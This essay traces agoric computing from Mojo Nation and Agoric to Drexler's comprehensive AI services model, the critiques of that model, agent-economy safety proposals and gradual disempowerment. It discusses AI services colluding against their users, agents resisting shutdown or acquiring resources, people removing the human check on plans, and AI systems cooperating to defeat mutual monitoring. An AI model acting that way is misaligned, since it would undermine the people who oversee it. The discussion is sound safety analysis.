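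The storage method made this worse. The software turned each file into eight pieces, any four of which were enough to rebuild it. Each piece was a quarter of the file's size, so the eight pieces took as much space as two complete copies. The table shows how often a user could retrieve a file under each method, assuming that every piece or copy is on a different machine and that the machines come and go independently.

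| How often each machine is online | Eight pieces, four needed | Two complete copies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 99% | 96% |
| 28% of the time | 16% | 48% |

Splitting files works well on reliable machines. But Wilcox-O'Hearn reports that even the machines that kept returning to the network were online only 28% of the time on average. At that rate, a file stored as two ordinary copies would have been about three times as likely to be available as a split file. Mojo Nation also treated new machines as equal in reliability to old ones, even though the time a machine had already been connected was a good guide to how long it would stay.

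The currency also had problems. In *The Mojo Nation Story*, McCoy (2005) recalls that users could set their own prices, and that some charged an outrageous amount to answer the "Hello" message with which two machines made contact. Early testers received a million Mojo each, according to Linux Today's *The Mojo Solution*. If each reply cost, say, 100,000 Mojo, a tester would run out after ten greetings, without having stored or downloaded anything. The company responded by giving its users more Mojo.

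Daniel Nagy, who was designing another online currency, argued in a comment on McCoy's account that this was hyperinflation and had destroyed the system. McCoy said that inflation had nothing to do with the failure. Nagy has a point about the money, because overcharging only moved Mojo from one user to another, but replacing the losses added to the total, so the currency was no longer scarce. However, the storage problem is enough on its own to explain why most people left within an hour.

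The overcharging also shows a weakness in the 1988 plan to start a market with default rules. If the default is to pay whatever a stranger asks, a few alert users can take everyone else's money, even if nobody can forge the currency. McCoy's company later made ordinary requests free and charged market prices only for immediate service, but didn't have time to test this properly.

Brian Warner, who joined a successor company in 2005, gives another reason in *Resurrecting Mojo Nation* (2012). He had heard that most users never adjusted how their agents traded, and that the program displayed their balance like the score in a game, which encouraged them to hoard Mojo. Warner's account is second-hand, but it fits the numbers. People who leave after an hour have little reason to compare prices, and Mojo bought nothing outside the network, so it was mostly useful as a score.

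The company ran out of money before its programmers could solve these problems. Schear (2005), in *The Mojo Nation Story*, says that it had only McCoy's own seed money, and that bad publicity about Napster, the music-sharing service that record companies had sued, scared off investors. McCoy blames his plan, which needed about eight things to work when his team could manage three or four at a time. By February 2002 the company had dismissed its developers. Engineering, management and timing all contributed to the failure, and Schear doubts that it offers clear economic lessons. The market had faults, but the network never worked well enough to show whether they were fatal.

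The projects that followed gave up the currency. Bram Cohen, who had worked on Mojo Nation, created BitTorrent, a program for distributing large files. Its users' machines favour those that send them data in return, a rule similar to TIT FOR TAT in Axelrod's tournament. The rule needs no bank, prices or accounts that last beyond the download. But it rewards people only while they are exchanging pieces of the same file. A contributor to *Resurrecting Mojo Nation*, on the tahoe-dev mailing list, complained that old files disappear because nobody earns anything by storing them. Drexler and Miller had designed storage rents to provide that income. Warner's project, the storage system Tahoe, also dropped the payments and concentrated on groups of friends and commercial networks, whose machines are more reliable.

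### Agoric and contracts in JavaScript

Miller, Tribble, Warner and Tulloh founded Agoric in 2018 to build software for contracts on blockchains. Miller had spent years at Google, and in 2007 he had joined the committee that sets the standard for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. He used that position to add features that capability security required. Agoric's contracts run in a restricted form of JavaScript that enforces this security. The company chose JavaScript because millions of programmers already knew it, whereas E, which had the same kind of security, required them to learn a new language.

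Agoric treats a place in a contract as property that its holder can sell. Suppose the owner of the steel database sells a customer the right to buy 1,000 answers next month at 2 cents each. If the normal price rises to 3 cents, that right saves its holder up to 10 dollars. The customer can sell it through the same auction or exchange program that handles currencies, because the software represents both kinds of property in the same way. This extends the 1988 idea of selling rights to future processor time so that it covers almost any agreement.

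The company's contract system, Zoe, also holds each side's property until a trade is complete. Each trader states what it offers and what it wants in return. Zoe ensures that the trader gets either what it asked for or its own property back, even if the contract's code has a mistake. This would protect a buyer of tokens very well. A buyer of stress calculations would have less protection, since Zoe could confirm that an answer had arrived but not that it was right.

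Agoric's blockchain started in November 2021 with a token called BLD, whose holders can vote on changes and support the network's operators in return for rewards. In 2022 it added IST, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. The company's undated *Who We Are* describes a team of about 20 people building automated products that work across several blockchains. These products mainly help people move and manage digital assets, so they are further from the 1988 proposal than the company's name suggests.

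Miller said in the interview that Agoric planned to use the escalator auction to schedule work on its blockchain, though the company's description of its products does not mention this auction. He also said that prices were "not the important early step". He now thinks programs first need secure property rights, so that people who know little about each other's work can safely combine what they have written. Inside a company, he added, programmers can tell the scheduler how urgent their jobs are, because the company has other ways to deal with anyone who abuses the system. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, the operators have to sell computing resources, mainly to prevent terrible allocations and only secondarily to find the best one.

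## From trading programs to comprehensive AI services

Miller and Drexler expected a computational market to allocate processor time, but they also thought that if enough people turned their knowledge into programs and sold the programs' work, the market as a whole would become a kind of artificial intelligence. In 2019, Drexler returned to the idea of AI as a collection of services, this time starting from how researchers develop software instead of how programs trade.

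### The marketplace of mind

Expert systems, the most prominent AI programs of the 1980s, took a long time to build because programmers had to get specialists to put what they knew into rules. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered such programs, held that "In the knowledge lies the power". The computer scientist Mark Stefik wanted a "knowledge medium" that would combine contributions from people across society. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler added that "In the incentive structure lies the power", because they thought people would contribute more if they could earn money from it.

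Suppose an engineer knows which welds crack in cold weather, and her program saves each customer 5 dollars by checking a design for them. While nobody else knows the rule, she can charge almost 5 dollars a check. Once rivals have learned it, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing, perhaps 1 cent. She has earned something for sharing what she knew, and in the end everyone can use it cheaply. But if customers can work out the rule from a few answers, her head start will be short and she will have little reason to write the program. (The figures are invented.)

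Miller and Drexler also argued that the market itself would be intelligent. A person taking an intelligence test pursues the tester's goals within a time limit. Miller and Drexler proposed to judge a market in the same way, by the range of goals it can achieve for people and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By this definition, a system can be intelligent without being an individual, being conscious or wanting anything. They also applied the definition to human society.

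The definition doesn't always rank one system above another. A market that can do 90 kinds of task, taking an hour for each, has more range than a program that can do 40 kinds in a minute each, but it is slower. The definition also counts the people who take part in a system. Miller and Drexler expected programs to hire humans for problems that needed human insight, so a market whose programs sent every hard question to a person could score very well, and its score wouldn't show how much of the work the software could do alone.

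### Services in place of one agent

Writers on the risks of advanced AI have often imagined it as a single agent that pursues its own goal and rewrites itself to become more capable. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) offered another model, comprehensive AI services. A service is an AI system that performs a bounded task, meaning it delivers a certain kind of result with limited resources in a limited time.

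Translation is one of his examples. A program may need to know a great deal about engineering and history to translate well, but its task ends when it delivers the text. An agent with an open-ended goal might gain by acquiring more computers or by preventing people from switching it off, but the translation program would not.

The route from such services to general intelligence has four steps:

1. Developing an AI system consists of tasks, such as collecting data, designing a network and testing the result.
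2. Services can take over these tasks one at a time.
3. Together, they then provide a further service, which is to develop new services.
4. When somebody needs something that no existing service can do, the development services make one that can.

If the engineer needed a stress analysis for a new alloy, for example, one service might gather test results, another train a predictor on them and a third look for errors. Together, the services could eventually cover any task, although no single service could. Drexler summarized this on a slide in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

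Progress could also speed up without any program modifying itself. A service that designs networks would help build its successor, and developers could test the successor before using it. Drexler distinguished the ability to learn from the ability to perform a task, since a translation service doesn't have to keep learning after its release. He expected people to keep making strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed, and to choose among plans that services had drawn up.

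He did not claim this would be safe in itself. Services could help people build dangerous agents, make malicious people more powerful, or supply addictive products. He also wrote that researchers needed to study how to prevent a system of services from starting to behave like an agent.

### Prices, competition and evolution

The two proposals agree that intelligence can belong to a system of many parts, but they organise the parts differently.

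| | Agoric market (1988) | AI services (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Programs own resources, and people own programs | Development may be scattered or highly centralised |
| Choice of supplier | By price and reputation | By how well a service matches the task |
| Competition | For customers' money | Between proposed answers, and between critics of them |
| New programs | Successful programs pay for copies and variants | Researchers and development services design them |

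In 1988, prices helped to decide which program did a job. Drexler's 2019 model can do without them at this point. One of its mechanisms describes every task and every service by a list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together, and passes each task to a nearby service. In a toy version with two numbers, one for engineering and one for language, the bracket request might be (0.9, 0.1), a stress-analysis service (0.8, 0.2) and a translation service (0.1, 0.9). The distance from the request to the stress-analysis service is

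√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14,

and the distance to the translation service is about 1.13, so the request goes to the stress-analysis service.

Searching by distance finds a program that can do the work, but it doesn't determine whether the answer is worth its cost or whether someone else needs the machine more urgently. An agoric system could combine this search with prices, so a business agent might find ten suitable suppliers by distance and then compare what they charge.

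The two proposals also use competition for nearly opposite purposes. The 1988 market relied on repeated dealings, because a seller that depends on future business has a reason to be honest. In 2019 Drexler wanted to stop AI systems from cooperating against their users. One service would propose a plan, and others would compete to find its faults. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for reporting a fault but could instead keep quiet, in return for a favour worth 2 points in a later round. If the services keep no memory of earlier rounds, none can return the favour, so the critic scores higher by reporting the fault. Repetition, which made TIT FOR TAT successful, would make this kind of collusion easier.

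The two proposals differ most on evolution. In the direct market of 1988, programs that earned money would multiply, and the survivors would behave as if they wanted profit. Drexler's later safety argument depends on services having no interest in anything beyond their tasks. He stressed in 2019 that engineering is very different from biological evolution, because developers choose a system for how well it does its job. But companies also keep and copy whatever brings in revenue, which is a form of selection. A service that makes it hard for customers to leave may outlast a better one. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that such pressures can produce agent-like tendencies and that AI can evolve quickly. Adding the 1988 market to the 2019 services would strengthen those pressures.

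### Resemblance and influence

Drexler helped to write both proposals, so the first probably influenced the second. *Reframing Superintelligence* thanks Miller, among several dozen others, and borrows a phrase from Chip Morningstar, who led the engineers at AMIX. But its reference list does not include the agoric papers, Hayek or Coase, and none of its 40 chapter titles mentions prices, markets or ownership.

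The best-documented link to that period concerns collusion. Drexler recalls that in about 1990 Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, encouraged him to write up a method for getting trustworthy answers from untrusted AI systems. He put it off for more than 25 years. The method relies on game theory, as *Comparative Ecology* did, but this similarity doesn't show that one led to the other.

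In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) points to a different precedent, Drexler's work on nanotechnology. Drexler had come to advocate manufacturing with atomic precision instead of tiny machines that copy themselves. In both cases he replaced something that reproduces or improves itself with a set of tools that make things to order. This parallel seems at least as close as the one with markets, since his nanotechnology and AI proposals both address the worry that a process will run out of control.

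### Would a single agent do better?

Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any one system could do everything, but he doubted that this would last. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Part of his case is that many tasks are hard to split between services. While writing his comments on Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, it may be more efficient to build them once, in a single system that can learn new tasks quickly.

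Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a related argument from the history of machine learning. Researchers had often built systems out of separate parts, each with a job people understood, and then found that one network trained on the whole task did better. He expected services to follow the same pattern, with systems of separate parts handling the hardest tasks at any given time and integrated ones replacing them as data and computing power grew.

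Drexler replied that "the whole task" is misleading when there are many tasks. Organic chemistry, traffic planning and ancient Greek have little to do with each other, so a system that covers all three gains little from linking them directly. Any method of integration that works inside one agent should also work between services. Shah accepted that modular systems would handle unfamiliar situations better, but he thought that people see tasks as separate partly because of the limits of their minds. He added that as services become more integrated, it gets harder to see what information each one holds, and the model loses some of its safety advantages.

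It may also be easy to turn services into an agent. Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about AI safety, asked what would stop somebody from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connecting both to the internet. Shah replied that people could still inspect the plan before anyone acted on it. That is an advantage over an agent whose plans nobody can see, but only if people do inspect the plan, and Dai was imagining someone in a hurry who had removed that check.

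The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued that there would be strong pressure to remove it. An AI tool that only advises people has to wait for them to act, and an agent can improve things that a tool cannot, including its own thinking. In Drexler's model, separate services can make these improvements. To reduce the delay, he suggested that people could delegate fast, routine decisions and keep the strategic ones. Ngo thought this would fail once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's advice. A company might then put its services under one system with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

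Ngo also thought researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services came first, because he considered the agents more dangerous. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points of risk, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. The argument depends on the two cuts being about equally difficult, and Ngo was less confident in it than in his other objections.

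### General models sold as services

The first large language models to attract wide attention appeared soon after Drexler's report. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and wrote in 2023 that these models were very different from anything he had anticipated. A single model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that putting many abilities into one system would add complexity for little benefit, although he didn't think the evidence against it was decisive. He also noted that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role.

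Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, explained the economics in the same year. Suppose it costs 10 million dollars to train a separate system for each task. A general model costs 500 million, and adapting it to each task costs another 1 million. The general model becomes cheaper from the 56th task onwards, and for 100 tasks the totals are 600 million and 1 billion dollars. Each further task then costs 1 million instead of 10, so companies can automate many tasks in quick succession. Few of them can afford the first 500 million, however, so the services may all depend on a handful of suppliers. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is Barnett's.)

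Narrower models are still useful because a large model costs more to run. But a market of models that share an origin is less diverse than it looks. If two independent critics each miss a tenth of the faults in a plan, about one fault in a hundred will escape both. If the critics are adapted from the same model and miss the same faults, a tenth will still go undetected.

Language models also got around the problem that the marketplace of mind was supposed to solve. Their developers trained them on enormous amounts of existing text, mostly without paying the writers. A model may have learned the engineer's rule about welds from a manual, in which case the model's owner collects the charge for each use. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI needed a new market to collect what people know, but weaker evidence about unpublished knowledge, which people may still want payment to reveal.

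Drexler was more accurate about the order of events. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him with predicting before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one mysterious, independent agent. By 2026 companies were selling general models as services and also running them as agents on long assignments. The issue's title, "My agents are working. Are yours?", reflects the second use.

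Many of these agents are not far from what Dai described. A program calls a model to get the next step, carries it out, returns the result to the model and repeats. Each call is a bounded service. If a call costs 8 cents, a thousand cost 80 dollars, and the loop can run for as long as somebody pays. Whether the whole system is a service or an agent therefore depends less on the model than on the limits its owner sets. The expense account in the 1988 proposal is one such limit, since an agent with 80 dollars stops after a thousand calls unless it can earn money and add to the account.

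Drexler still prefers to organise AI without independent agents. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his overview of 27 articles written over two years, he writes that "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity" and argues that people can steer even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows. This view is very close to the 1988 separation of intelligence from will. His argument is more convincing as an account of what people could build than as a forecast of what they will. An owner who wants an income without supervising anything may prefer an agent, whatever the advantages of a workflow. Drexler wrote in 2023 that people would probably develop general agents, even though services had made them less valuable.

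### Fences around a market of agents

If agents are going to trade with each other anyway, the rules of the market matter for safety. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind address this in two papers. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), they classify such markets by whether somebody designed them and by how easily money and effects pass between them and the human economy. They expect a market that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human economy, unless people act in advance. Their suggestions include auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, markets organised around a shared public goal, and digital credentials that show whom an agent represents.

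*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) starts from the possibility, close to Drexler's model, that general intelligence will first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Testing each agent separately could miss this. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that agents trade in a wholly or partly closed market, with lasting identities, reputations, auditable records, and circuit breakers that halt trading when something goes wrong.

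Auctions, budgets and reputations are common tools in economics, so their presence here is little evidence that Tomašev and colleagues took them from the agoric papers. Their advice also differs considerably from that of Miller and Drexler, who wanted their market to use real money and merge with the human one, and who were willing to start without safeguards against monopolies and slumps and see what happened. Equal budgets would avoid the problem that a market serves people in proportion to what they can pay, at least until some agents had won more than others.

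In a closed market, agents trade in credits that nobody can exchange for dollars, so a crash inside the market takes no money from anyone outside it. The drawback is that users may have little reason to earn the credits or spend them carefully, as happened in Mojo Nation, whose currency, Mojo, could not be spent anywhere else. Companies would probably want their agents to trade for something the companies could use, but each exchange with the outside could let a failure inside the market spread.

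## Civilization as a network of voluntary exchange

Miller and Drexler hoped that a market of programs would become intelligent as a whole, as they thought human society already had. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), they wrote that human society is arguably the most intelligent system then known. More than thirty years later, Miller and two co-authors used that claim as the basis for a book about how people and AI systems might share a civilization.

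### The argument for an intelligent society

Miller and Drexler argued in 1988 that people with different knowledge and skills, guided by market incentives, together achieve a range of things that only a superhuman genius could achieve alone. Their example was the computer industry, a small part of society that still achieves more, and keeps solving problems faster, than any individual could.

*Comparative Ecology* turns this into a thought experiment in which someone puts something in a box, passes in problems and offers of reward through a window, and sees which problems it solves. A box of algae and fish can convert light into chemical energy and do little else. A box containing an intelligent person solves more problems, and one containing an industrial civilization solves vastly more.

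Miller and Drexler also argued against the view that society is stupid. They granted that committees and crowds often behave foolishly, but compared judging society by them to judging a person's intelligence by her intestines. Individuals can also do some things that groups can't, but that doesn't make society stupid, just as Newton's inability to speak Urdu didn't make him stupid.

These replies are fair, but the main comparison is between millions of people and one person. Suppose 1,000 engineers spend a year designing a processor that none of them could design alone in a lifetime. The group can clearly do more than one person can, but the 1988 definition of intelligence also includes efficiency, and the example doesn't show that the group used its 1,000 years of work efficiently. The example also overstates the market's role, because the engineers probably took instructions from a single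 company and learned their trade at universities partly funded by governments.

By the 1988 definition, a society could be highly intelligent and still use its abilities in ways most of its members would hate. A country at war, for example, can be very good at solving the problems of war. The claim that civilization is safe as well as intelligent needs a further argument about whom it serves.

### Smart contracts for people without title deeds

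*The digital path*, an essay on poverty by Miller and Stiegler, extended the software ideas to human property. It started from the work of the economist Hernando de Soto, whose associates estimated that buildings without formal title in poor countries were worth 9.3 trillion dollars. A family may live in a house from which no neighbour would ever evict it, but a distant bank won't lend against the house because it doubts it could take possession if the family stopped paying.

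De Soto wanted governments to learn each village's own rules of ownership and bring them into national law. In Peru, his organisation helped a quarter of a million people register assets in four years. But fitting many local systems into a national one is slow, and officials and lawyers often resist it. Miller and Stiegler proposed using smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that carry out their own terms. Villagers could write their rules as code, and a well-known foreign company such as Citibank could run the register of titles without having to learn those rules.

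The program can change the name on a house's title, but it can't evict the people living there. Miller and Stiegler therefore suggested independent ratings of how likely each community is to honour a transfer. In an invented example, a house that would sell for 10,000 dollars is worth about 9,000 dollars to a lender as security if the village is rated 90%, and about 3,000 if it is rated 30%. Villagers would then have a reason to honour transfers, because each refusal would make all their houses worse security. But the whole village shares that loss, and some villagers may be related to the family facing eviction, so they may still refuse.

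Miller and Stiegler described their plan as untested. In *The Digital Path*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Stiegler counted his own science fiction novels as the plan's first implementation, at least as a thought experiment.

### Why larger gains might make agreement easier

Smart contracts are useful only to people who can find something to agree on. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers things as they were. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that advanced AI could make such changes much easier to find by greatly increasing the resources people have to share.

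Suppose A and B each own half of everything, and the total is about to grow. They can divide the new total equally, or A can try to take 90% of it. Drexler assumed that people value resources roughly by their logarithm, so doubling a person's resources is worth the same to that person whether they are rich or poor. The table applies this assumption, using natural logarithms, to the cases he graphed.

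| Growth in total resources | Each side's gain from an equal split | A's gain from taking 90% | B's gain if A takes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

If A takes 90% of the total, B loses heavily when the total grows by 50%, but still ends up with 200 times as much as before when it grows a thousandfold. Drexler said the billionaires could then build starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft, and added that he was serious.

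Taking 90% instead of half gains A 0.59 in every row, so on this scale growth doesn't make greed less rewarding. But it gives A much more to lose. Suppose a failed attempt leads to a conflict that leaves both sides where they started. With 50% growth, A should try to take 90% if the chance of success is above 41%. With thousandfold growth, the chance has to be above 92%.

The argument is therefore strongest when B can resist. If B is too weak to do so, A's chance of success may well be above 92%. Both sides also have to believe in the growth before it happens. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (AI Prospects, 2024), Drexler acknowledges that abundance doesn't satisfy people who want power over others. He thinks defences could keep the weaker side safe even when resources are very unequal, but leaves the details to further work.

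### *Gaming the Future*

In their 2022 book *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson combined these ideas into a plan for civilization. Allison Duettmann runs the Foresight Institute, which Christine Peterson co-founded.

The book starts from the fact that people want different things. Future minds may differ so much that nobody can sensibly weigh one mind's gains against another's losses. The three authors therefore judge a change by whether the people involved agree to it. Suppose Alice expects a plan to help her more than it hurts Bob, and goes ahead without asking him. Bob has a reason to stop her by force, so Alice has a reason to strike first, and they may end up in a fight that neither wanted. If each can count on the other to ask before acting, they avoid this.

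The Foresight Institute chapter *4. Skim the Manual* argues that civilization grows towards conditions people prefer, much as a plant grows towards the light without a plan. Its main evidence is that violence has declined and that the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell from about nine in ten in 1820 to one in ten in 2015. This is good evidence that life has improved, but weaker evidence that voluntary exchange was the cause, because governments also introduced compulsory schooling and built sewers with tax money during those two centuries.

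According to Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players*, civilization is already a superintelligence, and it is aligned with human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. The book therefore proposes admitting AI systems to civilization as new participants under the same rules, instead of having one AI run the world. One very powerful AI might have the wrong goals, and even a rumour that somebody was about to build it could lead a country with nuclear weapons to attack first. If AI systems can get what they want only by agreement, people don't need to give them the right goals.

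Much of this comes from the software proposal.

| | In the 1988 market | In *Gaming the Future* |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sphere | An object's data and resources | A person's body, and whatever people agree to treat as property |
| Agreements | Objects exchange messages, access and money | Smart contracts, some run by AI agents whose code both sides can inspect |
| Centres of decision | Many programs, with no central scheduler | Many states, companies, communities and AI systems that keep each other in check |

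A post office clerk doesn't need to know that a parcel is a birthday present, and the customer doesn't need to know the truck schedule. The counter between them works like an object's message protocol. The book also compares the United States Constitution to a secure computer system, because both give each part only the power it needs for its job.

Prices are less important in the book than in the 1988 proposal. The chapter on AI suggests they might help coordinate AI services like those in Drexler's 2019 model, but the book mostly discusses consent, contracts and security. This emphasis fits Miller's later view that secure property rights have to come before prices.

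### Force outside the computer

Human society has nothing like encapsulation to make theft impossible. *Markets and Computation* lists other differences between computers and society. Programs need not affect others that haven't consented. Owners can copy a specialised program almost instantly and get rid of the copies later without causing anguish. In 1988 these differences were reasons to expect markets to work even better among programs than among people, but they are problems for an argument that reasons from programs to people.

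A smart contract can prevent a thief from taking Alice's money without her key, but he could still threaten her until she uses the key, and the program would then record a valid payment.

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson consider the means of doing harm more dangerous than intelligence. Foresight Institute's *2. Overview* calls for secure software at every level and for defence systems in which many parties monitor each other. One historical model is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which ended a thirty-year religious war and obliged France and other guarantor powers to defend the settlement.

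The Foresight Institute chapter on AI acknowledges that such a balance can fail if one party becomes too strong. It can also fail if the parties that are supposed to watch each other join forces. The same chapter mentions research in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate where people would not expect it, and warns that AI systems might become better at cooperating with each other than people are. Encapsulation can't prevent this, because every agreement between the AI systems would be voluntary.

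Foresight Institute's *10. Iterate the Game*, the book's last chapter, also acknowledges that three parts of the proposed defences depart from the book's preference for order that nobody planned: a physical enforcement mechanism, a system of property rights and an architecture for commerce based on cryptography. It justifies them on the grounds that future generations won't have any choices to make if a war or a single dominant AI comes first. That is a good reason to have some enforcement, but whoever provides it will have a power over everyone else that no program in the 1988 market had over another.

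### What people start with, and who else is affected

Voluntary trade starts from what people already own. Suppose Alice owns the only well in a dry valley and charges Bob a day's wages for a day's water. Bob agrees because he would otherwise die, and both prefer the sale to no sale, so it passes the Pareto test. Opening the well to everyone would fail the test because Alice would lose income, even if her grandfather had stolen the well.

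People often reject an unfair offer even when accepting would leave them slightly better off. *4. Skim the Manual* treats this as a human tendency towards envy and comparison that limits what people can achieve by agreement. But refusing can be sensible, since anyone known to accept every offer will probably get worse ones.

Duettmann began publishing a shorter version of the book online in October 2024. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, connects it with d/acc, a movement to speed up defensive technologies in particular, and with the Foresight Institute's grants for AI projects. The revised chapter on voluntary cooperation, *2. Skim the Manual*, followed in January 2025.

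The revised ending, *7. Iterate the Game*, concedes more about property than the original did. It describes every right beyond a person's control of their own body as a convention, and taking someone's goods counts as involuntary only where people have agreed that the goods are property. So consent can't justify the initial distribution of property, because people need to know who owns what before they can tell a sale from a theft.

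The ending instead offers a practical answer, which is that the rules should leave future participants so well off that they would rather keep the rules than risk overthrowing them. This gives powerful people a reason to share with anyone who could cause trouble, but not with people too weak to threaten the arrangement.

A trade can also hurt people who took no part in it. Suppose a power station and its customer each gain 3 dollars from a sale, and the smoke costs each of ten neighbours 1 dollar. Both traders agree to the sale, but the twelve people end up 4 dollars worse off in total. The book defends independent agreements on the grounds that most people's activities are not strongly connected to most other people's. That is true of nearly every purchase taken alone, but the small effects of billions of purchases can add up.

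As an example of a shared resource, the book describes a common stream in the Swiss canton of Valais, where people may draw water in return for a few days of maintenance work each year. The three authors point out that these communities are small and that mountains keep outsiders away. The world as a whole can't exclude people who don't do their share.

### People whose work earns little

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that civilization has served people fairly well for a different reason, because it has needed their work. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of the economy's output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. People can buy what they want mainly because others pay them to work. If AI systems did the work instead, most of the money would go elsewhere and the market would serve whoever received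 it, even if nobody used force or broke a contract.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued in 2018 that AI differs from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks while people moved to more complex ones. AI could compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, leaving them few better jobs to move to.

The book's reply is that people could still trade with AI systems that were better at everything. Suppose an AI can check 100 designs or write 50 reports in an hour, while a person can check 1 design or write 2 reports. The AI gives up two designs for every report it writes, and the person gives up only half a design. Both can gain if the person writes reports and the AI checks designs. Economists call this comparative advantage.

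The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't determine what the person earns. Suppose running the AI costs 10 cents an hour, and its owner can run as many copies as customers want. Competition brings the price of a report down to 0.2 cents, so the person earns 0.4 cents an hour. She would earn more if computers were scarce, or if customers wanted something that only people could provide. (The figures are invented.)

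People could also live on income from property or on money from the government. If their share of all income fell to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would be ten times as rich as before but would have little influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Drexler's argument from abundance is a reasonable answer to the fear that relative disempowerment would make people poor, but it doesn't address absolute disempowerment.

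People also need some way to keep their 1%. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by taxes on AI companies to have less reason to look after their citizens. Redistribution is also awkward for *Gaming the Future*, because governments collect taxes from people who haven't individually agreed to pay them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI improves without interruption while people lose their influence. If AI development depends on a stable economy, a fall in most people's incomes might disrupt it before people lost all their influence. But such a disruption would be a bad safeguard, since it would come only after many people had become poor.

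The revised ending of the book goes further than Kulveit and colleagues in one respect. It quotes, and largely accepts, the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that competition will eventually push most of our descendants close to subsistence. It argues that minds doing knowledge work could live at subsistence without suffering, and that some people could choose to stay out of the competition, in pockets of wealth far larger than today's world. But a program at subsistence only has to pay for its computing, while a person needs food and somewhere to live. In the example above, 10 cents an hour keeps the AI running but wouldn't feed a person. People could stay in a pocket of wealth only if they already owned enough to live on and the AI systems outside continued to respect their property.
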